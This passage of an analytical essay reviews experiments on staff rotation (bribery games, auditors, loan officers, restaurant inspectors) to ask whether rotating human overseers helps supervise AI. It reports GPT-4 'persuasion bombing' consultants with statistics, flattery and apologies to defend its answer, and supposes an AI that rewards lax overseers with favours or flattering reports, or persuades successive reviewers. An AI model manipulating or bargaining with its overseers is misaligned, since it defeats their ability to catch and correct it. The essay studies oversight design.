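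Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they saw it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The research was of some use, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many participants seem to have treated finding no contradictory evidence as confirmation. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

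Participants each spent around 16 hours on research, and their accuracy improved, but no further than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4 unread. Someone who started at even odds would typically have given the right answer a probability of about 76% by the end. Participants without the research suggestions answered 74% of the questions correctly and those with them answered 73% correctly, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time.

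These changes in confidence happened within each question, so they do not show that the effect lasted or built up over the weeks of the study. Because every participant answered the questions in a random order, Recchia and colleagues could use the same data to test whether people deferred to GPT-4 more on the fortieth question than on the fourth. Their published analysis does not include that comparison.

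Asking the AI to justify itself may be even less effective than searching online. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school, describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues. In the study, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and tried to validate its answers.

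When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it first produced more statistics to support that recommendation. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the user. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

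*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the whole study included 244 consultants. If the 72 were the only ones who tried to validate the output, fewer than a third challenged it. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology in education, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 might sometimes have been defending a reasonable choice. The study still documents how the model responded to objections, but it is weaker evidence that those responses made consultants approve bad advice, because consultants chose when to push back and the worst answers may have provoked the most questions.

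Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from a 2022 study in which people used a language model to answer factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. This hints that long exchanges do not help, but hard questions probably cause both long conversations and mistakes, so it does not prove that the model talked people out of correct answers.

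One remedy Walsh recommends is checking facts outside the chat. That would keep the overseer away from the AI's counterarguments, but the freelancers did their research outside any chat and still became more confident in wrong answers. Checking might work better if the person doing it had not already seen the AI's answer.

Rotation would not prevent the escalation that the consultants encountered, because the AI escalated as soon as someone objected. A new overseer who challenged the AI's first proposal would get the same barrage of statistics as the colleague he replaced. Rotation could still help if overseers gradually stop objecting because each objection leads to another long argument. The consultants worked on a single task, so testing this would require counting the same people's objections over several weeks.

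## Rotating officials in bribery experiments

None of the experiments described so far compared people who rotated with people who stayed. Economists have made that comparison in bribery games, because governments rotate officials to stop them from forming corrupt relationships. In 1998, for example, Germany's federal government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in sensitive posts. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) ran what he believed was the first experiment on whether rotation reduces bribery.

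He had reasons to doubt that it would. Bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and a committee member deal with each other over a single decision. In laboratory games, anonymous strangers who meet only once often trust each other with money and repay that trust. Evidence from real offices could not easily settle the question, because corruption is hard to measure and governments tend to act after a scandal, when officials have become more careful anyway.

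### Abbink's bribery game

The game comes from *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999). One player is a firm and the other is a public official, and each round has up to four steps:

1. The firm decides whether to offer the official a bribe of one to nine talers, the currency of the experiment. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, even if the official refuses it.
2. The official accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the firm pays the bribe and she receives three times the amount, because the same sum means more to an official than to a large firm.
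3. After an accepted bribe, a lottery decides whether the authorities discover it. The chance is 0.3%. If they do, both players lose all their earnings and drop out.
4. The official chooses between an honest and a harmful decision. The honest one gives both players 36 talers. The harmful one gives the firm 56 and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the room.

The instructions did not mention bribery. They called the players 1 and 2 and the decisions X and Y. The table shows how a bribe of 6 talers changes the payoffs, excluding any losses caused by other pairs.

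| | Firm | Official | The 16 others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe refused, honest decision | 34 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe accepted, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe accepted, harmful decision | 48 | 48 | −48 |

A successful bribe gives the pair 24 talers more than honesty would and costs everyone else 48 in total. If all nine pairs in the room did this, each person would end the round with 24 talers instead of 36. In the earlier experiment, the harm to others had almost no effect on how often people bribed or returned the favour, but the small risk of exclusion reduced corruption.

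If both players were purely self-interested, the firm would not offer a bribe in a single round. When the official makes her decision, she already has the money, and the harmful decision pays her 6 talers less than the honest one. She would therefore keep the bribe and decide honestly. The firm can foresee that a bribe would leave it with 28 talers instead of 36.

Players who reason perfectly and care only about money would still not exchange bribes if they played 30 rounds with the same partner. They would not exchange one in round 30, because there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. Nothing they do in round 29 can then affect round 30, so they would not exchange one in round 29 either, and the same argument works back to round 1. Abbink and colleagues prove that bribes do not occur in any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning a combination of strategies in which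 no player could gain by changing only his own.

Real people seldom reason backward from round 30. Suppose a firm pays 6 talers every round for as long as the official returns the favour. An official who keeps the money and decides honestly gains 6 talers once, but loses 12 in every later round if the firm stops paying. Even one more round would make the favour worth returning. If she meets a different firm next time, she no longer has this reason to return it. Rotation should therefore reduce bribery, because the same firm and official can't repay each other in later rounds.

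### Fixed pairs and changing partners

Abbink compared 18 pairs who stayed together for 30 rounds with 54 students whose partners changed at random every round. The computer matched these students within nine groups, each with three students playing firms and three playing officials. The 30 rounds took a little under an hour.

| | Fixed pairs | Re-matched every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
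| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

With rotation, average offers fell by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. Rejection rates did not differ detectably, and in both conditions officials often refused small bribes and seldom refused large ones. But officials with changing partners returned the favour less often.

Some of the drop in favours could have come from the lower offers, since a small bribe may not seem worth repaying. When Abbink analysed small and large offers separately, officials with changing partners still returned fewer favours in both cases, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.13 and p = 0.08, one-sided). The evidence that officials returned fewer favours for the same bribe is therefore only suggestive.

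Bribery also became a poor investment. With changing partners, firms made an offer in about a third of the rounds, so at most 43% of offers can have bought a harmful decision. A firm that offers 6 talers gains 12 if the official returns the favour and loses 8 if she keeps the money without doing so, so it must succeed 40% of the time to break even.

The firms' reactions fit the explanation based on future rewards. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more on average after a harmful decision than after an honest one. With changing partners, the difference was only 1.20 talers, because a firm could no longer reward the official who had helped it. The difference was still positive for 16 of the 18 firms for which Abbink could calculate it. Firms that had just lost a bribe became wary of the next official too.

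Such reactions could in theory keep corruption going among strangers. *Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting* (Shen, Betz and Ortmann, 2014) cites work by Kandori and Ellison on "contagious" punishment. If a cheated player punishes whomever he meets next, distrust spreads until it reaches the original cheat, so even a self-interested player may prefer to honour the bargain. This is more likely in a small pool. Abbink's firms met each official about ten times on average, but they did not know how small the pool was and could not recognise anyone in it. His experiment therefore tested rotation with anonymous, unpredictable contact, and rotation might reduce bribery less in an office of ten people who all know one another.

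The main weakness is that the data on fixed pairs came from the earlier experiment, run in November 1998, while Abbink collected the data on changing partners in March 1999. He used the same laboratory, software and instructions, apart from the paragraph on matching, and excluded anyone who had taken part before. But he did not assign people at random to the two conditions, so the students who came in March may have been more honest or more cautious than those in November. The difference would have to be large to explain a two-thirds drop in harmful decisions, and later experiments offer a partial check.

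### Later tests of the same idea

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) compared fixed and changing partners in both countries. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2021) changed the game so that officials had committed to returning the favour for a bribe. The table shows how each side behaved under rotation.

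| | Firms | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink | Offered less | Accepted as readily, but returned fewer favours |
| Bühren, Germany | Offered bribes less often, and smaller ones | Returned fewer favours |
| Bühren, China | No significant change | Returned fewer favours |
| Fišar and colleagues | Offered bribes as often | Accepted fewer, and made fewer harmful decisions |

Under rotation, officials made fewer harmful decisions or returned fewer favours in every row, whereas firms cut their offers in only two. This is mildly encouraging for AI oversight, since the official is the player who resembles the overseer.

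Rotation may have reduced bribes in China by an amount too small or too variable for the experiment to detect. Bühren discusses social norms such as reciprocity and trust as possible reasons for the pattern. Firms that expect strangers to repay a gift will keep paying for some time after the strangers stop reciprocating.

Fišar and colleagues use a quantal response equilibrium to explain why rotation did not change firms' offers. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and they make mistakes more often when they lose less by them. Firms in the experiment kept offering bribes that officials rarely accepted, which makes sense if a refused offer costs the firm little, as it did in Abbink's game. A study of overseers should measure their decisions separately from the attempts to influence them, because a researcher who counted only the attempts in this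 experiment would have concluded that rotation had no effect.

Their result also complicates the explanation based on broken promises. Officials in Abbink's game could take a bribe and give nothing in return, and rotation made this more common. If officials are committed to returning the favour, rotation can only work by making them less likely to accept the bribe. Rotation reduced harmful decisions in both experiments, but the corrupt exchange broke down at different steps.

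*Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool*, a Czech laboratory study from 2014, contradicts the other experiments. It modified Abbink's game to test whether the time between rotations matters, and found less bribery without rotation than with it and no effect of the interval. The modifications may account for the reversal, and the Czech research register files the study under "other results" rather than as a journal article. It is the only one of these experiments that varied how often people rotated, which any employer would have to decide. But if rotation did not reduce bribery at all in the modified game, the lack of a difference between intervals is weak evidence about the best interval where rotation does work.

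### Rotating all or part of a chain of review

Many organisations have more than one person check a decision, and replacing all the checkers is expensive. In *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020) tested whether replacing only some of them is enough. Their game imitates emissions trading, in which a firm needs a permit for every unit of pollution it reports and so saves money by under-reporting. An outside verifier checks the firm's report, and an official may then carry out a spot check. In most of the schemes that Shen and colleagues reviewed for their 2014 talk, the firm chooses and pays its own verifier.

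A false report succeeds only if the verifier conceals it and the official does not check it. In the version presented in the talk, a firm that under-reports offers a transfer of one to nine units of money. If the verifier agrees and the official does not check, the firm pays this sum to each of them, and each receives three times the amount. For example, a firm that hides six units of pollution at a permit price of 6 saves 36. If it offers a transfer of 4 and the false report succeeds, it pays 8 in total, and the verifier and the official receive 12 each.

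| | Firm | Verifier | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report, no check | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| True report, check | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| False report, verifier refuses | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| False report, verifier agrees, no check | 58 | 42 | 48 |
| False report, verifier agrees, check | 0 | 0 | 66 |

If a check exposed the firm and the verifier, they earned nothing more in that six-round part of the experiment, while the official received 36 in each remaining round. The firm and the verifier could write to each other in a chat box, but neither could talk to the official.

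The experiment had four conditions: nobody rotated, only the verifiers rotated, only the officials rotated, or both did. People rotated within groups of three firms, three verifiers and three officials. According to the 2020 article, rotating both verifiers and officials significantly improved truthful reporting by firms and truthful verification by verifiers. Rotating only one of them did not, and no form of rotation significantly changed how officials behaved.

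The 2014 talk gives effect sizes for 198 participants. The table below shows regression coefficients relative to the fixed groups, with significance levels in brackets for significant differences.

| | Only verifiers rotated | Only officials rotated | Both rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report succeeds | −0.259 | −0.348 (5%) | −0.528 (1%) |
| Firm under-reports | −0.287 | −0.309 | −0.459 (5%) |
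| Verifier conceals a false report | −0.397 | −0.525 (5%) | −0.716 (1%) |
| Official checks | +0.225 | +0.576 | +0.322 |

The slides do not name the statistical model behind these figures, which are not percentage points. If it was a probit model, a common choice for yes-or-no decisions, a verifier who would conceal half of the false reports in a fixed group would conceal about 24% under complete rotation, about 30% if only the officials rotated, and about 35% if only the verifiers did. Under a logit model, the other common choice, the figure for complete rotation would be about 33%.

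On these estimates, partial rotation looks weaker than complete rotation but not useless. Its effects on successful false reports, under-reporting and concealment are all in the same direction and between about half and three quarters as large. Shen and colleagues also had less chance of detecting these effects, because budget constraints led them to recruit fewer students for the two partial conditions (45 in each, compared with 54 in each of the others). In 2014 they reported that rotating only the officials had some significant effects, but the 2020 article does not report this. A significant result for complete rotation and an insignificant one for partial rotation do not establish that the two differ.

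Another weakness is that Shen and colleagues tested complete rotation first, planning to abandon the partial versions if it made no difference. Students in the later conditions may therefore have differed from those in the earlier ones, as in Abbink's study. They also had to drop 10.4% of the data, because a check had removed the firm and the verifier from the remaining rounds. This removes known cheats from the later rounds and makes a condition look more honest. The share dropped was 10.2% under complete rotation and 8.3% in the fixed groups, a gap too small to explain much of the effect.

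### Why replacing one reviewer may not be enough

Future rewards explain less here than in Abbink's game. A verifier cannot take the money and then report honestly, because accepting the transfer means passing the false report. The danger to the firm and the verifier comes from the official. In a fixed group, they can try one false report, see whether the official lets it pass, and become bolder. Rotation makes what they learned about that official less useful. In their talk, Shen and colleagues attribute the result to uncertainty about the official. They say that firms' and verifiers' beliefs about the official affect whether they cooperate, and that fear of a check can be enough to stop them.

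This helps to explain why a new verifier alone made little difference. The new verifier could reach an agreement with the firm by chat, and the familiar official remained in place. Participants used the chat in 78.5% of cases when only the verifiers rotated, compared with 75.6% in fixed groups and about 66% when the officials rotated, whether or not the verifiers did too. Where nobody was caught, two or three lines per round were usually enough to reach an agreement, and rotation can do little to disrupt a corrupt relationship that is so quickly rebuilt.

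The officials' unchanged behavior is harder to explain, but rotation may have hardly altered their incentives. In the example, an official who exposes a false report gains 18 at once (66 instead of 48) but loses 12 in each remaining round (36 instead of 48). With two or more rounds left, she earns more by staying silent. Under rotation she still expects transfers from the next firm, provided that other firms cheat too. Rotation therefore takes away much less of her future income than it took from Abbink's officials, who could lose it by disappointing one particular firm.

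Another explanation may be that officials did change their behavior but the experiment was too small to show it. The estimates for checking were positive in all three rotated conditions and highest when only the officials rotated. That condition also lost the most data to exposed cheating, 13.7%, although this share depends partly on timing, because cheating exposed earlier in a part removes more rounds.

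For an AI, the equivalent chain might be a first reviewer who works with it every day and a second who checks a sample of what the first has approved. Replacing the first reviewer each week would not help much if the AI could win over each newcomer in a few messages and the second reviewer was known to be lax. Replacing the second reviewer might help more, but the evidence for that is two significant results in the 2014 talk, and the published article found no significant benefit from rotating only the officials. Adding people without rotating them may do harm. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015), groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in offering bribes and in receiving them.

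### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Shen and colleagues' talk also cites a field experiment in support of rotation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in India. Plants in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a random sample of their reports rechecked. Auditors reported more truthfully under the new system. But the experiment changed the assignment, payment and checks together, so its results don't show how much the assignment contributed. Central payment by itself gives auditors less reason to please a plant, however long they work with it.

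*Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* examined Chinese provinces from 1998 to 2013 and found that the proportion of rotated officials had little effect on how vigorously a province enforced anti-corruption rules. National priorities mattered much more. Enforcement is a different outcome from the bribery measured in the games, because a province can prosecute corruption vigorously while its rotated officials take as many bribes as anyone else.

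### A persuasive AI without a bribe

In the bribery games, two parties knowingly gain at the expense of others. The official can see how much each decision pays her and how much it costs everyone else, so she knows which decision is harmful. In signal detection theory, this means her sensitivity is perfect and only her willingness to reject can change. An overseer who approves a bad proposal, however, has often failed to see that it is bad. The games provide no evidence that rotation would help overseers recognize bad proposals, and a newcomer's unfamiliarity with the AI could make recognizing them harder.

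A persuasive AI also doesn't need to be able to reward its overseer later. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI was enough to shift people's opinions, without any hope of a later favour. Rotation therefore has no such incentive to remove, and it gives the AI a series of people who have not heard its arguments before.

Some rewards do exist in AI oversight, but they often come immediately. A developer who approves an agent's command gets his program finished, and an employee with a quota gets through the queue sooner. In Abbink's game, this would be like raising the official's payoff for the harmful decision from 30 talers to 40. She would then choose it over the honest decision, which pays 36, without any bribe and however often her partner changed. Employers would have to change the payoffs instead of rotating staff, for example by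 removing the quota.

The analogy is closer if the overseer and the AI exchange favours over many sessions. An AI might remember that an overseer had let its shortcuts pass, and reward him with extra help or flattering reports of his work to their employer. The overseer could realise this and keep approving the shortcuts so that the favours continued. Rotation is a plausible remedy, but only if the two cannot easily resume the arrangement.

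Abbink's players could not recognise one another when they met again, but an AI that keeps notes on its overseers could recognise them. If five overseers rotate among five AIs every morning, each overseer returns to the same AI on the sixth day, and both may expect this. If the five AIs are copies of one model with a shared memory, each overseer may in effect have had a single partner all along. An employer who wanted to reproduce Abbink's conditions would have to give the AIs separate memories or ensure that overseers did not return.

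Goodwill does not depend on any future exchange. In *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring*, Chu, Fisman and colleagues (2020) studied the rotation of Chinese government auditors and attribute their findings to leniency by auditors who came from the place they were auditing. Such auditors' loyalty predates the audit. Overseers of AI systems may similarly start work already fond of an assistant they use at home.

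The two kinds of influence should look different near the end of a posting. An overseer who goes easy on an AI because he expects something in return should become stricter as his known departure date approaches, while one who just likes or believes the AI should stay equally lenient through his last day.

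## Rotating auditors and loan officers

An auditor checks a company's accounts and can refuse to endorse them, so the job is more like an overseer's than the officials' jobs in the bribery games were. The company also pays the auditor, and legislators worry that the two become too close. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must hand the client over after five consecutive years. The European Union went further and required companies to change auditors from 2016, as Posner (2015) reports. Opponents of these rules object that each handover loses knowledge about the client. An experiment published in 2015 suggests that newcomers also lack confidence in their reading of the person they are judging.

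### Asking about honesty or dishonesty

In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015), students played managers and auditors in anonymous pairs over a computer network. According to Accounting & Compliance Alert's *Academic Report Questions Benefits of Auditor Term Limits* (2015), the experiment lasted 90 minutes and had 226 participants, all college students. Half kept the same partner for all 20 rounds and half changed partners. The instructions described the roles in neutral terms.

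In each round the manager chose conservative or aggressive reporting and could make non-binding claims to the auditor. The auditor chose a low-effort or high-effort audit. *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, Bowlin and colleagues' summary of their own study, explains the incentives. The auditor did better with low effort if the manager reported conservatively, and with high effort if he reported aggressively. The manager did better with aggressive reporting if the auditor made little effort, and with conservative reporting if she made a lot.

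Neither player could therefore settle on one choice. If the auditor always checked thoroughly, the manager would report conservatively. The auditor could then save herself the effort, but the manager would start reporting aggressively again. To decide well, the auditor had to guess what this particular manager would do in that round.

The researchers asked half of the auditors to judge how honest the manager was and the other half how dishonest he was. Logically, the wording should not matter, because an auditor who sees a 30% chance of dishonesty also sees a 70% chance of honesty. The researchers used the dishonesty question to represent professional scepticism, which regulators want auditors to show. Posner, quoting an article from CFO.com, gives these results:

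| Question put to the auditor | Partners | Low-effort audits | Aggressive report and low-effort audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How honest? | Fixed | 64% | 33% |
| How honest? | Rotated | 53% | 23% |
| How dishonest? | Fixed | 54% | 25% |
| How dishonest? | Rotated | 64% | 38% |

The last column is the closest measure of false approval in this game. Rotation reduced this rate by 10 percentage points among auditors who asked about honesty and increased it by 13 among those who asked about dishonesty. If the groups were equally large, the average was 29% with fixed partners and 30.5% with rotation, so rotation would seem to make almost no difference if the wording were ignored.

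Extra low-effort audits explain less than half of the 13-point increase in failures. With fixed partners and the dishonesty question, 46% of low-effort audits (25 out of 54) were of aggressive reports. With rotation, the share was 59% (38 out of 64). If it had stayed at 46%, failures would have risen only to about 30%. Either managers reported aggressively more often, or auditors became more likely to choose low effort when the report was aggressive. An employer would want to know which, because only the second would mean that rotated auditors were worse at telling good reports from bad.

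These percentages are from 2015. In 2024 Bowlin and colleagues published a one-page correction in the same journal. Its catalogue entry has no summary of the change, so it is unclear whether the correction affects the percentages or the conclusion.

### Confidence in reading the other person

Bowlin and colleagues explain the reversal with support theory, the idea that people judge how likely something is by how much evidence for it they can bring to mind. An auditor who has dealt with one manager for many rounds feels able to read him, and she finds plenty of evidence for whichever trait she is looking for. She becomes too trusting if she is looking for signs of honesty, and checks more if she is looking for signs of dishonesty.

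A rotating auditor knows that she will not have a long relationship with the manager, and she feels less competent to judge him. She finds little evidence that he is honest or that he is dishonest. If she is asking whether he is honest, this lack of evidence leaves her doubtful and she checks, but it reassures her if she is asking whether he is dishonest.

On this account, familiarity strengthens whichever suspicion or trust the question prompts. The usual argument for keeping experienced people is different: they know more. The students with fixed partners may have known very little more about them, since they met for at most 90 minutes and never saw each other's faces, but they would only need to feel that they knew more.

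The explanation fits all four results, but one experiment with students is limited evidence for it. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each of the four conditions had only about 28 auditors. Piercey's business school, the Isenberg School of Management, nevertheless reported in a news item only that mandatory rotation inhibits scepticism, omitting the half of the experiment in which rotation helped.

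In the same item, the researchers advise newly rotated auditors to focus on disproving what managers tell them rather than verifying it. Looking for documents that contradict a manager can produce evidence even if the auditor has never met him. This is different from judging whether he is dishonest, so the advice is consistent with the finding that rotated auditors who asked about dishonesty did worst. The experiment did not test this advice, because the students could only choose how much effort to make.

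The result suggests that two measures that each sound sensible may work badly together in overseeing AI. An employer who fears that an AI is deceiving its overseers might replace them every week and tell each newcomer to judge how likely the AI is to be lying. In the experiment, that combination of rotation and the dishonesty question produced the most failures. Rotation with the honesty question and fixed partners with the dishonesty question did about equally well, and Bowlin and colleagues prefer the fixed partners because rotation is expensive.

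An overseer often does not have to decide whether an agent is honest, because he can check its proposal himself, for example by opening the script it wants to run and seeing which files it deletes. The auditors' problem is likely to be most relevant where he cannot do this and has to decide how far to trust the AI's account. Even then, a new overseer may feel confident from the first day because he has used a similar assistant for years.

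### Company records

Archival studies, which use data on real companies, have not settled whether long relationships harm audits. Many compare clients that have had the same auditor for different lengths of time, and their results conflict. Bowlin and colleagues point out that auditors tend to drop their more aggressive clients and that aggressive companies change auditors more often, so the relationships that last tend to involve companies that already had better accounts. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* (Zhou, Weber and Wen, 2024) found that such differences exist when a relationship begins. It found no evidence that quality changed with tenure when it followed the same pairs of client and audit firm over time. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, which uses data from the US audit regulator, likewise found no average decline over a partner's term and little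 benefit from a new partner taking over. However, *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) found that misstatements took longer to be discovered when the audit firm had served for longer. Bowlin and colleagues' experiment would also have shown an average effect near zero without the two questions, so the null results do not rule out that rotation helps some auditors and harms others.

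### The last year with a client

Planned rotation can change an auditor's behaviour before anyone replaces her. Supporters of rotation expect her to work harder in her final year because a successor will read her files. But Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told regulators in 2012 that an auditor does not know where the problems are in her first two years and has no reason to care about them in her last one or two. He concluded that a five-year limit wastes most of her term.

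In the University of Washington dissertation *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, Winn (2014) tested both predictions with 98 professional auditors, almost two-thirds of them partners. Each imagined being a partner with two clients and planned the year's hours. The larger client had taken 1,440 hours the year before. Winn told some participants they would keep this client and others they would have to hand it over the next year. She also varied whether the client's audit was likely to attract an inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator, which can impose penalties. The table shows the average change in planned hours for the larger client.

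| Risk of inspection | Keeps the client | Hands the client over next year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −28 | −62 |
| High | +41 | −7 |

Auditors who expected to leave a client planned 39 fewer hours on average for its audit than those who expected to stay, a difference of less than 3% of the previous year's total. They instead gave about 36 more hours to a client they would take over later. On the old client's audit, they planned 30 fewer hours for reporting and reviewing the financial statements and 22 more for documenting their work. Winn treats documentation as less useful for the quality of the current audit, but acknowledges that it may help the successor learn about the client. Part of the change may therefore be a careful handover.

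Auditors planned about 61 more hours on average when an inspection was likely. Winn concludes that the prospect of inspection mitigates the effect of rotation, because the remaining drop of 7 hours was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But when an inspection was likely, auditors who expected to hand over the work still planned 48 fewer hours than those who expected to stay, compared with 34 fewer when it was unlikely. The threat of inspection increased planned work in both groups without closing the gap between them.

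Winn also tested whether departing auditors would stand up to a client more firmly than those who were staying. Participants learned that the accounts probably contained a $500,000 error, which the client's finance chief did not want to correct. The two groups proposed about the same correction. However, 94% of all participants proposed some correction, and many chose exactly $500,000, which the instructions described as the most likely amount. The case was so easy that it was unlikely to reveal a difference between the groups.

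The study measured plans for imaginary clients, and Winn's main results exclude 13 people who failed attention checks or gave extreme answers. When they were included, the effects had the same direction but weaker statistical support. Data on real audit hours are consistent with her finding but don't confirm it. She describes a Korean study by Bae, Kallapur and Rho in which audit hours fell over the three years before a compulsory change of firm. However, Korean clients are also barred from dismissing a new auditor for three years, which may reduce the auditor's incentive to work hard. Hours also fell over partners' terms in the American data, perhaps because partners became more efficient.

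According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, a study of junior auditors by Rowley, Hammersley and Ricci similarly suggests that expecting to continue with a client can increase their effort and scepticism, though not in all circumstances.

An overseer who moves to another AI on Monday may similarly spend Friday reading about the new one. Employers are unlikely to discover this by asking. Winn's participants said that partners generally work slightly harder in their final year, although they had just planned to do less work themselves.

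### A successor who will see the loans

Loan officers at a large bank in Argentina became more candid when they expected to be replaced. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied the officers' reports on the companies they lent to. The 2008 draft describes 100 officers and 1,248 companies. Each officer recommended how much to lend and rated each borrower's risk every month, with 1 as the safest. Bank policy recommended moving a borrower to another officer after three years. Of the officer-borrower relationships that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months.

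The researchers compared the ratings with later defaults, taking into account how other banks rated the same companies. At the end of an officer's first year with a borrower, companies rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than companies rated 1. At the end of the second year there was no difference, because officers had given good ratings to risky companies. During the third year they downgraded many of these, and the difference rose to 28 points.

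The improvement came before the handover and also occurred among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers, so a successor's fresh look cannot explain it. The companies had not become easier to assess either, since a computer-generated rating, based on financial data that the officers could not adjust, showed no similar pattern. If the officers had simply been learning, their ratings should have improved steadily, but they got worse for two years and then recovered.

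Hertzberg and colleagues explain the pattern by the officer's double role. She helped to arrange the loan, so bad news about it reflects badly on her, but finding that news shows that she is observant. In a simplified version of their model, suppose half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 80% of the time and an unskilled officer's 20%. Skilled officers notice 75% of bad loans and unskilled ones 25%. The bank expects officers to keep bad news to themselves, so it learns nothing from silence alone. The table shows the probability the bank assigns to an officer being skilled after she has discovered that a loan is bad.

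| What happens | Bank's estimate that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports it | 43% |
| She keeps quiet and nobody replaces her | 50% |
| She keeps quiet and her successor reports it | 20% |
| She keeps quiet and her successor reports nothing | 60% |

Without a successor, a loan officer protects her reputation better by staying silent about a bad loan. A successor of unknown skill would notice the loan half the time. Her expected estimate after silence is then 40%, the average of 20% if he notices and 60% if he doesn't, so reporting the loan herself becomes slightly better. The successor has no reason to protect her, because he did not arrange the loan and gets credit for finding the problem.

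The officers' careers fit this account. Officers who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. When a successor exposed the problem, the penalty was two to four times as large according to the draft's introduction, and four to five times as large according to its results section. Officers who downgraded a borrower in their first six months suffered no penalty. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings as the three-year limit approached.

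### What a successor can discipline

Winn's auditors also knew that a successor would review their work, yet they planned less work. One likely reason they differed from the loan officers is that a loan officer only had to report what she already knew, while an auditor had to spend more hours looking. The bank also reduced the portfolios of officers whose successors exposed bad loans, whereas Winn's instructions mentioned no penalty if the next partner found a mistake.

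Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that rotation disciplines loan officers when the bank has hard information, meaning facts that others can verify. If the relevant information is soft, such as an impression of a borrower's character, the bank cannot tell whether the officer or her successor caused a bad result, and both may make less effort. An employer who wants rotation to discipline overseers should therefore record what each overseer saw and the reasons for each approval.

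Suppose an overseer approves an agent's design for a customer database on day 3 and notices on day 12 that it exposes customers' addresses. If he expects to stay, he may keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out, because reporting the flaw means admitting that he missed it. If he knows that a colleague will take over on day 20 and recheck a sample of his approvals, he has a reason to report it first. An overseer who becomes stricter in his last week may therefore be worried about what his successor will find, so the change doesn't prove that he had been exchanging favours with the AI.

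The employer might not have to replace an overseer at all. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could rotate loan officers at random, because the threat of rotation alone improved their reporting and fewer handovers would cost less. Rotating overseers at random would also preserve more familiarity than replacing all of them. However, Bowlin and colleagues attribute rotated auditors' lack of confidence partly to knowing that the relationship would be short, so the mere possibility of a handover might also lower overseers' confidence somewhat.

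The prospect of a review discourages an overseer from hiding a fault he knows about. If the AI has persuaded him that its design is safe, he knows of no fault to report, and the prospect of a review would help only if it made him check the design again. The AI may also persuade his successor. In the loan example, if the successor's chance of noticing the problem fell from 50% to 25%, the officer's expected estimate if she stayed silent would rise to about 46%, and hiding the bad loan would once again be her better choice.

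## First and repeat visits by restaurant inspectors

It is hard to tell from company records what a new auditor adds, because auditors and their clients can choose each other, but restaurants don't choose their hygiene inspectors. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010, and found that inspectors reported more violations on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones. Whether this supports rotating the overseers of an AI depends on why inspectors reported fewer violations on later visits.

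### A jump with every new inspector

The 358 inspectors checked the same 55 items, from food temperature to fire extinguishers. Returning inspectors reported 7.38 violations per visit on average, and inspectors new to the restaurant reported 9.36, or 27% more. The gap was 37% for critical violations, such as rodents or faulty wiring.

Most of these inspectors were new to the restaurant but experienced at inspecting. The average inspector had done about 1,500 inspections, so a typical newcomer was like Ben in the first section, who knew the task but not the particular AI.

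Reported violations at a restaurant jumped when a new inspector arrived, fell sharply on her second visit, changed little after that, and jumped again when the next inspector took over. Lasting improvements in the kitchen cannot explain this pattern, because the restaurant would have had to get worse every time the inspector changed.

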